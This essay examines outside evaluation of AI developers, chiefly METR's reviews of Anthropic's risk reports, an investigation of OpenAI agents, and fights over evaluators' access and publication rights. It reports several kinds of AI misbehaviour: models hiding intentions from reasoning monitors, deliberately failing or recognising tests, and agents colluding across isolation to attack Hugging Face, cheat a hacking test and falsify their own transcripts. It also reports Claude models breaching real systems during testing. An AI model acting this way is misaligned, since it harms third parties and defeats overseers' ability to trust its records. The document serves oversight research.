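Anthropic wrote its first report of this kind partly as practice. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the models Anthropic offered that summer carried a very low but not quite negligible risk of sabotage. They defined sabotage as a model acting on its own in harmful ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, for example by planting a hidden weakness in code or corrupting a future model's training data.

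Their case depended mainly on the claims that Claude Opus 4 is unreliable at very complex tasks, can't reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and probably has no dangerous goals that persist from one conversation to the next.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how a small team checked this argument between August 20 and late October. Anthropic gave the team the unredacted report, sample data from its alignment tests, and the evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 fell below one of the company's danger thresholds.

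METR also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that METR wanted to rely on and Anthropic had to confirm or deny. For example, Anthropic had to say whether it had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a relevant ability, and whether anyone had seen the model fail tests on purpose. It also had to say whether it knew of anything else that researchers would consider essential for judging the model's dangerous abilities.

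That last item is a clever way to deal with selective evidence. If a developer leaves out an awkward document and signs the checklist, it has made a false statement rather than merely been unhelpful. METR asked Anthropic to let its own employees read the answers, which would have given many people a chance to notice a false one.

One answer turned out to be wrong, or at least too confident. Companies read their models' reasoning traces to look for bad intentions. If training penalises a model for writing such intentions down, the model may learn to stop writing them down while still having them. Anthropic first told METR that this training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that it might not have been, and revised parts of the report.

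The facts were in Anthropic's training records, so a tester with an API account could hardly have discovered this. Anthropic's own staff, not METR, found it there after METR had asked a specific question and then asked for more than a one-line answer.

METR's draft review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones. The drop doesn't measure Anthropic's corrections exactly, since some of the final issues were new and Anthropic also fixed some that METR had raised only in conversation. METR defines a significant issue as one that creates real uncertainty about a claim but doesn't overturn the report's main conclusion.

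The most important remaining disagreement was about hidden motives. Anthropic argued that if Opus 4 had a deceptive plan, it would have had to devise it without writing any of it down, which seemed beyond its abilities. METR replied that concealment might not require planning, because training could have made it a habit, especially if the training had penalised visible signs of bad intentions. For the same reason, METR thought Opus 4 might recognise a test without writing anything about it, which would make Anthropic's alignment tests less reliable than the company claimed.

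METR was also unimpressed by some of Anthropic's evidence from auditing games, including the one in which Marks, Treutlein and colleagues hid a reward-hacking objective in a model. The planted behaviours were so broad and easy to trigger that METR was not surprised that auditors had found them. The auditors' success was therefore weak evidence that Anthropic would catch a rare or subtle flaw.

Even so, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. It based this partly on experience with earlier models and on how limited Opus 4 was.

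Parts of the review still depended on trust. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. Interviewing employees who have not seen the company's checklist answers is a good way to catch misleading answers. METR had arranged such interviews but had done only one by publication. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the answers.

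### What the outsider added to the internal review

Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger wrote an internal review of the same pilot report for Anthropic, and Bowman and colleagues released it alongside METR's. Comparing the two reviews doesn't cleanly show what an outsider adds, because Anthropic gave METR a draft of the internal review soon after METR started work. We therefore can't tell what METR would have found alone, and agreement between the reviews is not independent confirmation.

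The correction about training pressure is the best evidence that METR added something. Anthropic's internal reviewers had apparently already drafted their review by then, but the company still gave METR an answer that it later had to revise. Although an internal reviewer could have asked the same question, and would probably have got the answer faster, METR was the one who asked it.

METR also had information from outside Anthropic. It had measured the time horizons of several Claude models, and Anthropic let it talk to Apollo Research about what Apollo had seen when testing an early version of Opus 4.

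Readers also have more reason to believe an outsider than Anthropic's own reviewers about whether the redactions hide anything embarrassing, because those reviewers work for the company that made them. METR compared the public and private versions and reported that the redactions were small, that Anthropic had marked them accurately, and that they concealed commercial or dangerous details. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic also described in general terms some of what it had removed about the differences between its models.

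Anthropic could run a cleaner comparison with almost no extra work by having both teams write down their objections before either read the other's. This would show how much the two checks overlap, and so how much the outside one adds.

### Two reviews of Claude Opus 4.6

METR's next review, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), covered Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic again gave METR an unredacted version of the report, and it also answered more than two dozen questions.

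METR (2026) agreed in March that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it was less satisfied with how the developer had reached that conclusion. It thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the alignment assessment. It also knew of some mild misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, so it suspected there was more. METR said it was more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

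In May, METR relied even more heavily on this kind of outside evidence when it reviewed a different part of Anthropic's argument, the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work that the tests could no longer set an upper limit on its ability. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

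According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the crucial question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months. Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met this threshold.

Five of the 16 had first given an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic followed up with those five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one of the five never directly answered the question, so the accurate result was that 15 of the 16 put the chance below 50%.

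Anthropic had already disclosed in the public system card that five people gave different answers at first. METR learned of the missing answer only by writing to Anthropic. A careful member of the public could have noticed that the survey looked unreliable, but not that Anthropic had miscounted the answers.

The survey's design was a bigger problem than the miscount. The lowest answer anyone could give was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. The result would have been the same whether all 15 respondents thought the chance was 40% or 1%, and a 40% chance would not support a claim that the risk is very low.

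METR found several other ways in which the survey could have made the model look less capable:

- Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on them, but it had only summaries of those conversations.
- The survey opened by telling employees that it was a main input for deciding whether the model had reached a danger level. The table with the crucial question was labelled as being about capabilities "we don't expect to see".
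- Sixteen is a small number of people, and METR's own experiments on AI and programmers' productivity had made it doubt that people judge such effects well.

METR also objected to Anthropic's reasoning that the risk was low because the model couldn't fully automate AI research. If AI systems did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people only chose the overall direction, progress could still speed up enormously. Anthropic would need to rule out that case as well.

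METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating an important field of research.

This is some reassurance that Opus 4.6 itself was not dangerous, but METR had its extra evidence largely because the model was already in public use. Anthropic released the model on February 5, METR began its review on March 6, and the review appeared on May 8. A developer deciding whether to release a new model doesn't have three uneventful months of public use to cite. If the model had been more dangerous, the only evidence would have been the same weak survey and whatever tests outsiders had managed to run beforehand.

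METR published a second version of the May review because it expected Anthropic to correct its account of the survey. That version dropped one significant issue and one minor one, since Anthropic only had to reword a sentence to fix them. METR kept its objections to the answer options, the framing and the logic, because rewording couldn't fix those. For future surveys, METR recommended more participants, neutral wording, and either an option for "very unlikely" (below 1%) or a free choice of percentage.

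### Two reviews of the August 2026 report

Anthropic's next report, the much longer *Risk Report* (2026), lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. METR had raised this concern in both of its sabotage reviews. The report also includes Claude's own review of the misalignment assessment, but that review is not an independent opinion.

METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's Risk Report on very different terms. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they called their October review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it and did neither. In a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi writes that METR questions the report's methodology but affirms that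 the risk is low.

METR's November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was part of its eleven-week investigation inside Anthropic. For the review, METR had a private version of the Risk Report and extensive other data that Anthropic has not published. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

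The two judgments are compatible, because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger does. The disagreement still matters, because a company that sets its own threshold and judges whether it has crossed it has an incentive to decide that it hasn't. METR's opinion gives the public a second assessment of the same evidence, and METR had seen enough of that evidence to make its disagreement hard to dismiss as uninformed.

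The two reviews covered different sections, so we can't tell from them how much the extra access changed METR's conclusions. A reviewer with only the report can find gaps in its reasoning, as METR did with the full-automation argument in May, but needs data from inside the company to tell whether the company has described its own progress correctly.

People with no special access can also review a developer's reasoning. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) complains that Anthropic several times concedes a version of his objections and then leaves its conclusions unchanged. He also notes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees Anthropic's public mission, could have requested an outside review of the August report but hadn't when he wrote.

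METR has yet to reject Anthropic's overall conclusion in a published review, so its verdicts alone give readers no information. But METR also published its reasons, and in May those amounted to saying that Anthropic had failed to make its case. Nobody has seen what happens when METR concludes that an Anthropic model is too dangerous, and until recently Anthropic could have vetoed a review with that conclusion.

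### Reviewing a method instead of a conclusion

Reviewers can also examine how a developer plans to measure a risk. METR did this for OpenAI's gpt-oss, a family of models whose weights anyone can download. In October 2025, METR published details of its recommendations and OpenAI's follow-up. The recommendations covered experiments OpenAI ran under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks.

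Advice on methods is most useful while the developer can still act on it. METR criticized the Anthropic survey after the 16 employees had answered, so Anthropic could only apply the advice to future surveys. If METR had seen the questionnaire first, Anthropic could easily have added a "very unlikely" option. Early review is especially valuable for a model with downloadable weights, because the developer can't recall the copies if a later review finds a mistake.

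However, a good method doesn't guarantee an honest account of the results. A reviewer who approved the plan but never saw the data couldn't detect a miscount like the one in Anthropic's survey.

### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, outsiders had claims to check about what many agents had done and why, rather than about whether a model might misbehave.

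On July 28, METR published proposals for how independent researchers could investigate such incidents. It argued that a thorough investigation requires settling which questions to answer, what access is needed to answer them, and how the investigators will share what they find. The next evening, three investigators arrived at OpenAI: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was working under contract to METR.

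*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) addressed seven specific questions about the agents, including what they had done, how they had worked together, and why they had joined an attack they recognised as outside their assigned tasks. It did not cover earlier incidents in training, a later breach of OpenAI's infrastructure, OpenAI's internal investigation, or the company's plans to prevent a repeat. The investigators didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, and confirming its claims was not part of their job.

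OpenAI gave the outside evaluators more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning. It also raised the usual limits on how fast they could query its models. The evaluators used roughly $400,000 in free API credits.

This was generous by the standards of the field, but the time was short. Three people worked for six days, at most 18 working days in total, which comes to about 72 very long transcripts per person per day. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

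OpenAI had originally planned for two days. The investigators raised questions in their first report about how OpenAI had put the data together, and OpenAI invited them back for two days in August to answer these and run more experiments. They warned in their second report that the data was incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back again and gave them a fuller set of transcripts.

At first the investigators thought that a label recurring in the agents' messages referred to a phase of a joint project. They learned only on the third visit that it was the name of an agent, one of the main organisers. If the investigation had ended on schedule, they might have published a mistaken account of how the agents coordinated.

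Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had worked out how to communicate with each other, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face. The agents had been trying to cheat on a test of hacking ability, often because they had mistakenly been given an impossible task. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

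**Sharing the findings.** The investigators could always describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. Their private report quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it in the report.

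They also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, and readers can't tell how much the tone changed because they can't see the draft. By contrast, METR said it changed neither its conclusions nor its tone when Anthropic reviewed the 2025 pilot review before publication.

The investigators acknowledge reasons they might have been lenient with the company. METR needs to stay on good terms with developers, and they worried that a harsh report could discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators. They write that these considerations affected some of their judgment calls during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their substantive conclusions.

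Sydney Von Arx complained that OpenAI's later agreements give assessors too narrow a scope of access, and the same complaint applies here. OpenAI set the dates under investigation and excluded its own conduct. Readers would have learned little from the outside report about whether managers had ignored warnings or whether OpenAI's new safeguards would work.

Wijk and colleagues instead think the exercise "sets an excellent precedent". OpenAI brought them in during its own investigation, shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts, and responded to complaints about the data by supplying more. No law required this, and a company mainly interested in hiding things would not have given outsiders the agents' raw reasoning.

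The report is good evidence about the agents but poor evidence about OpenAI. It would set a bad precedent only if companies or governments treated this kind of investigation as a full account of an incident. An inquiry into why a dangerous experiment went wrong also has to cover who approved it, what they knew, and whether the proposed remedy is adequate.

### Evidence the developer selects

Evidence supplied by a developer may leave out the worst problems, either because the company hides them or, as Anthropic's hacking incidents suggest, because it fails to find them.

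In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during hacking tests. It had found them by using an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, and Anthropic came across these transcripts in August while assembling material for METR.

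Preparing evidence for METR, an outside evaluator, led Anthropic to discover that its own account was incomplete before METR had analysed anything. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. The search found no further cases as serious.

The fourth incident happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, the model whose risk reports METR reviewed in March and May. In March, METR drew some of its confidence from the lack of major incidents since the model's release. That was still accurate, because the January incident happened in testing, before the release. The model had been told it was in a simulation, so the incident isn't straightforward evidence of bad intentions. But it would have been relevant to both reviews, and neither METR nor Anthropic knew about it.

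METR had anticipated this problem in its 2025 review, which advised Anthropic to put more effort into collecting and documenting incidents, and to share them with reviewers, if it wanted to use the absence of worrying incidents as evidence. As with any clean result, the weight of a finding of no incidents depends on how likely the search was to detect them if they had occurred.

Outsiders can reduce the effect of selection by choosing the sample themselves. Suppose a developer holds 1,000 transcripts, five of which show serious misbehaviour. If the developer picks 100 to share, it can leave out all five. If the reviewer picks 100 at random, the chance of including at least one of the five is about 41%, and with 600 it rises to about 99%. The reviewer has to know that all 1,000 exist, so a complete list of the records can be more useful than a large selection chosen by the developer.

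Written assurances and interviews help with records that the reviewer can't list. METR used a checklist to get specific statements from Anthropic, and planned to test those statements by questioning employees who hadn't seen the answers. One interview is a weak test, though, because an employee may not know about a problem in another team, as many people at Anthropic presumably didn't know about the missing transcripts.

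None of these methods solves a problem found in the Hugging Face investigation, where the agents had tried to tamper with the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated, though every case they saw was small. An honest developer could hand over every record it has and still mislead a reviewer if the model under investigation has altered some of them.

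METR argued in October that companies should treat the tools that record what AI systems do as security-critical infrastructure. Before reading any transcripts, an outside reviewer should also ask whether the agents could have changed them.

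## How evaluators negotiate access and the right to publish

Outside evaluators who work inside an AI company see what the company agrees to show them, and they publish what their contract allows. The two sides usually settle these terms in private. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI publicly promised outsiders much deeper access, and the terms became the subject of a public dispute.

### Why developers limit access

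*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven ways in which outside access can go wrong. The list comes from Google-supported workshops that the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, held with evaluators, security specialists and AI companies. An outsider, or a criminal who has broken into the outsider's computer, could steal the model, reconstruct its abilities without stealing it, tamper with it, or find a way around its safeguards. The other three risks are an accidental leak, stolen login details, and an account that stays open after the evaluation has ended.

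The risks of giving evaluators access depend on the kind of access, so Hurel and colleagues rate each risk separately for six kinds. They criticize the field for having no shared account of these risks. Developers therefore restrict access out of general caution, and evaluators can't get information they need.

In August 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. Attackers stole a key to public models and later systematically probed METR's internet-facing infrastructure. METR believes they reached no sensitive information in either incident. The stolen key gave access only to what any paying customer could use, so this is weak evidence that outside access has done any harm. The incidents more strongly suggest that a small nonprofit holding several companies' secrets is a target.

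AI companies also fear that embedded evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals, according to a Reuters story carried by The Indian Express. Companies and evaluators have discussed having company employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. If such a ban covered whole organisations instead of individual staff, METR could not work inside Anthropic and OpenAI at once, and the field has too few organisations to replace it easily.

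Supporting evaluators also takes staff time. Someone has to assemble records, set up accounts and answer questions, and the people best able to do this are often safety staff, who are already busy before a release.

The hardest disputes concern facts that are both commercially valuable and relevant to safety. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites details about computing power and training as examples of what the company can't share publicly. A rival could use these details to plan its own models. But a reviewer who doesn't know how much computing power went into a model can't tell whether it improved because the company used more of it or because AI had sped up the research.

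### What evaluators offer and what they want

Evaluators try to earn access by protecting confidential information. METR gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers evaluating that model can see its answers. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, restricts most logins to approved devices, and puts new staff through mock questioning to practise keeping secrets. It warns them that even confirming that METR lacks access to something can reveal information.

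This discretion limits what the public can learn from METR's staff. Outside official publications, they may comment on a developer using only public information. A researcher who has seen something worrying at a company therefore can't mention it in a public debate, and what the public learns depends largely on what METR's contracts let it publish.

In September 2026, evaluators set out their minimum conditions in a public letter, asking for control over their own findings, broad access to the companies, and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. On October 14, METR also proposed private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access, according to CNA.

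Evaluators also want to be able to say what they could not check. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency". The developer gives up little, because an evaluator can report that it was refused some training records without revealing what is in them. This disclosure greatly helps readers decide how much weight to give a clean result.

### Working on the developer's premises and machines

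Some of these conflicts have technical solutions. The simplest is for the evaluator to come to the developer's office. During their three-week review of OpenAI's monitoring system, the researchers from METR and Redwood Research read internal code and documentation and spoke to some technical staff. CNA reports that OpenAI had someone accompany the researchers on site, and that they worked on OpenAI's devices, which "never left the premises".

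Escorted on-site visits make it hard to copy files, but they also slow the work. Evaluators can't reread a transcript after the visit or easily bring in a colleague who knows the subject. An escort also makes it harder for employees to speak candidly.

A **secure room** is stricter. The developer puts the material on a computer with no internet connection, the evaluator leaves their phone outside, and someone checks any notes the evaluator takes out. Courts use similar arrangements in software lawsuits when experts for one side have to read the other side's source code. A secure room suits documents and code that an expert can understand by reading. It is less useful for experiments, which need far more computing power than one machine can provide.

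For experiments on a model's internals, the developer can run the evaluator's code on its own servers, as Casper and colleagues suggested in 2024. Suppose an evaluator wants to test a probe for lies:

1. The evaluator writes the code at its own office and tries it on an openly available model.
2. The developer's security staff check that the code doesn't copy the weights or connect to an outside computer.
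3. The developer runs the code on a server that already holds the model. The activations stay on that server.
4. The evaluator receives the results, such as the probe's error rate and the replies it flagged.
5. The evaluator changes the code in response to the results and submits it again.

Limiting the size of the results an evaluator can take out protects the model's weights well. A model with 500 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. At a limit of 10 megabytes a day, an evaluator would need about 270 years to smuggle out the whole model. The limit doesn't protect secrets that fit on one page, such as a description of a new training method, so developers will still ask for redactions.

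The arrangement has weaknesses for the evaluator too. If the security check takes two days, an evaluator with ten days of access gets at most five attempts. The developer also sees the test and could use it to prepare later models. And the evaluator has to trust that the server is running the right model. A cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from the weights that changes if anyone alters them, partly solves this last problem. The evaluator can compare the fingerprint of the model it tested with that of the model the developer later releases, if someone the evaluator trusts computes both.

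### The terms of the Frontier Risk Report

In early 2026, METR persuaded four competing companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, to give it access at the same time to their most capable internal models, including raw reasoning traces, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The companies also gave METR private information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public facts it could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which appeared in May.

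The companies had no right to approve the public report itself. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. This was an improvement on earlier agreements, which had required METR to submit certain reports to companies for approval.

But each company could leave silently at any point before it approved the release of its information. A company with an alarming private report would have had the strongest reason to leave. Readers can't tell whether a fifth company joined and then left, because the published report would look the same either way. The report is therefore weaker evidence about AI companies in general than about the four that stayed.

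METR also let the companies redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. It told readers about a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it admits was a subjective judgment. Some interesting supporting details were therefore removed without a note.

METR says its working relationships with the companies also affected the design of the process, including the silent exit, and some smaller decisions. It challenged relatively few redactions, sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

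METR stands by its conclusions, and leaving out weak claims is often just good editing. Avoiding comparisons is harder to justify to readers. A customer or regulator would want to know which of the four companies was the most careful, and METR was better placed than almost anyone to tell them.

### From the September pledges to the October dispute

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the AI industry to slow down and proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. He said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". The same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access", and a few days later OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence".

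At the end of the month, Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which included independent evaluation as one of its four safety measures. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it fits on one page and, according to The Indian Express, does not specify how the evaluations should work. That left the companies and evaluators to negotiate who would see what.

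Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as October 5, both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. One of the two people said that by October 8, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed. Reuters published the story the following week.

Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and what they published. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while the two sides got used to working together. OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. It said it normally redacts confidential information, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

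These accounts conflict less than the headline suggests. Anthropic's reply confirms that it wanted approval rights over some evaluators. OpenAI's reply doesn't specify how much it would call confidential, and a company that can remove any confidential fact has a lot of control over a report even if it makes no other edits. Reuters also saw a contract that could stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Such clauses are common in the technology industry, but most of what an evaluator learns inside an AI company could count as confidential.

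### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its terms for evaluators, which have three tiers, on October 15. Evaluators in the lowest tier conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Those in the top tier have similar publication rights and also get access like an employee's. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier so far. SecureBio is in the lowest, though Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after its current review.

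METR's six staff have Anthropic computers, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic's employees can talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information and details of the models' architecture.

The first two exceptions are unlikely to matter much for judging how dangerous a model is. The third might, because METR's review of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max relied on the architecture having no risky changes. At Anthropic, METR would apparently have to take the company's word for this, or persuade it to let someone read the relevant documents in a secure room.

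Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories defined in advance. METR can then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the removed information.

METR had discussed redactions openly before the October agreement. When METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March, it assessed the scope of Anthropic's redactions and whether it agreed with the reasons given for them. In 2025, after OpenAI had reviewed METR's report on GPT-5, METR's Lucas Sato listed online what METR had removed, including details of its assurance checklist and some longer extracts from reasoning traces. He said the removals had not affected the report's conclusions or tone. The October agreement gives METR the right to be this open even when it disagrees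 with the company.

Anthropic compares its scheme to banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that the comparison works against Anthropic, because large banks get teams of examiners with decades of practice, whereas METR has six people. Another difference is that a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners.

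Anthropic announced in September that its first embedded evaluator would be Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture. According to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will fund this work directly, and Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. The two companies have also run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025.

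Accenture's partnership with Anthropic fits badly with Anthropic's own requirement that evaluators be financially independent of the company they evaluate. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic, but it presumably earns more from the partnership if businesses trust Claude. The evaluators who published the open letter objected to this kind of tie, arguing that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the company it assesses.

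### A conclusion without its evidence

METR's November assessment of how fast AI research was accelerating at Anthropic is an early example of how a large redaction affects a report. METR began the work before the embedded programme, under separate terms that let Anthropic redact any non-public information. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk and tell readers whether its findings depended on redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

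Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that explaining exactly what was driving the acceleration would be commercially damaging and could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

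That argument is reasonable, and it would hold even if Anthropic had no commercial competitors. But it would also justify redacting almost any detailed evidence about AI progress, including evidence that made Anthropic look bad. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have drawn a different conclusion from it. Readers of the public version can't interpret that evidence for themselves because they can't see it.

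One solution would be for a second group of outsiders to read the full version and confirm that the evidence supports the conclusion, without publishing the evidence. This would protect Anthropic's secrets, and readers would not have to rely on METR's word alone.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI's negotiations took place after it fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. On October 1, OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information and violated company policies. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*, this included work involving an outside organisation that evaluates AI models.

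Korbak was the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research when they investigated the attack on Hugging Face. He said OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he communicated with METR. In Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, he is quoted as saying that "talking to METR" was his job and that OpenAI gave him no further details. The three fired researchers wrote in an open letter that Balesni, who worked with other companies on making sure AI models can still be monitored, had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni said he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety above the company's short-term interests.

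OpenAI rejected this. In an October 9 statement, printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the three described in their letter, but it did not say what the breach was. It also said that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and that it remains very forgiving of good-faith mistakes.

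Outsiders can't tell who is right because the published accounts don't specify what information the three researchers shared or who received it. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* notes that the Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, did not connect the dismissals to the Hugging Face investigation.

The dispute may affect evaluators regardless of who is right. An employee who sees a colleague lose his job after dealing with METR, and doesn't know which conversation caused it, has good reason to say less to the next evaluator. OpenAI could reduce this problem without discussing the case by publishing clear rules on what staff may tell evaluators. Anthropic's agreement with METR does roughly this by naming the few off-limits subjects and permitting the rest.

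### OpenAI's November contracts

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out common procedures for working securely on site, resolving disputes and disclosing conflicts of interest, but access varies a lot between assessors.

Apollo Research is to have six people inside OpenAI for four months. If all six work full time, they will have roughly 500 person-days, nearly thirty times what the three Hugging Face investigators had in the summer. Apollo will publish two reports. One will cover whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers. The other will cover how the models behaved in tests and internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect subversion.

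OpenAI has a list of employees who may talk to Apollo's staff. If anyone else approaches them, Apollo's staff have to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio. Before publishing what an employee says, Apollo has to find independent evidence or get OpenAI to confirm the statement formally. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

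Some rule like this makes sense, because one employee's recollection may be wrong. But a warning about a colleague's mistake is most valuable when nobody has written it down. Under this procedure OpenAI will usually learn what the employee said, so someone who saw what happened to Korbak may decide not to speak.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states its terms unusually openly. Transluce staff, subject to OpenAI's approval, are to spend six weeks on site from early December, reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests. They will have access to raw reasoning traces, transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs, and at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI supplies the devices and pays for the computing power, but Transluce accepts no fee. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and it will publish what it asked for and what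 OpenAI refused.

Transluce controls its report, with two exceptions. OpenAI can ask it to redact intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. The second restriction is severe, since a company may use its most capable model internally for months before the public can. Transluce will give an unredacted version to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone with authority over the company should at least see those results.

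METR's agreement covers misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and METR can set its own priorities within the agreed access. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the work is "less expansive" than METR had proposed. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of them. thezvi thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work.

The publication terms of recent evaluations differ in ways that are easy to miss:

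| Evaluation | What the company could remove or block | What the evaluator could disclose about it |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, four companies (early 2026) | Any non-public information about itself | Redactions that METR thought highly relevant |
| METR and Redwood Research on OpenAI's monitoring (July to August) | Sensitive information; the public got only a broad summary of a 61-page report | Nothing without OpenAI's agreement |
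| METR on Claude Opus 5.5 (September) | Anthropic could review and edit the summary; METR approved the final text | That Anthropic had this right |
| METR on research acceleration at Anthropic (November) | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it |
| METR embedded at Anthropic (from October) | Narrow categories defined in advance | Whether each redaction was justified |
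| Apollo Research at OpenAI (from November) | Confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions limit its conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI (from December) | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | Whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

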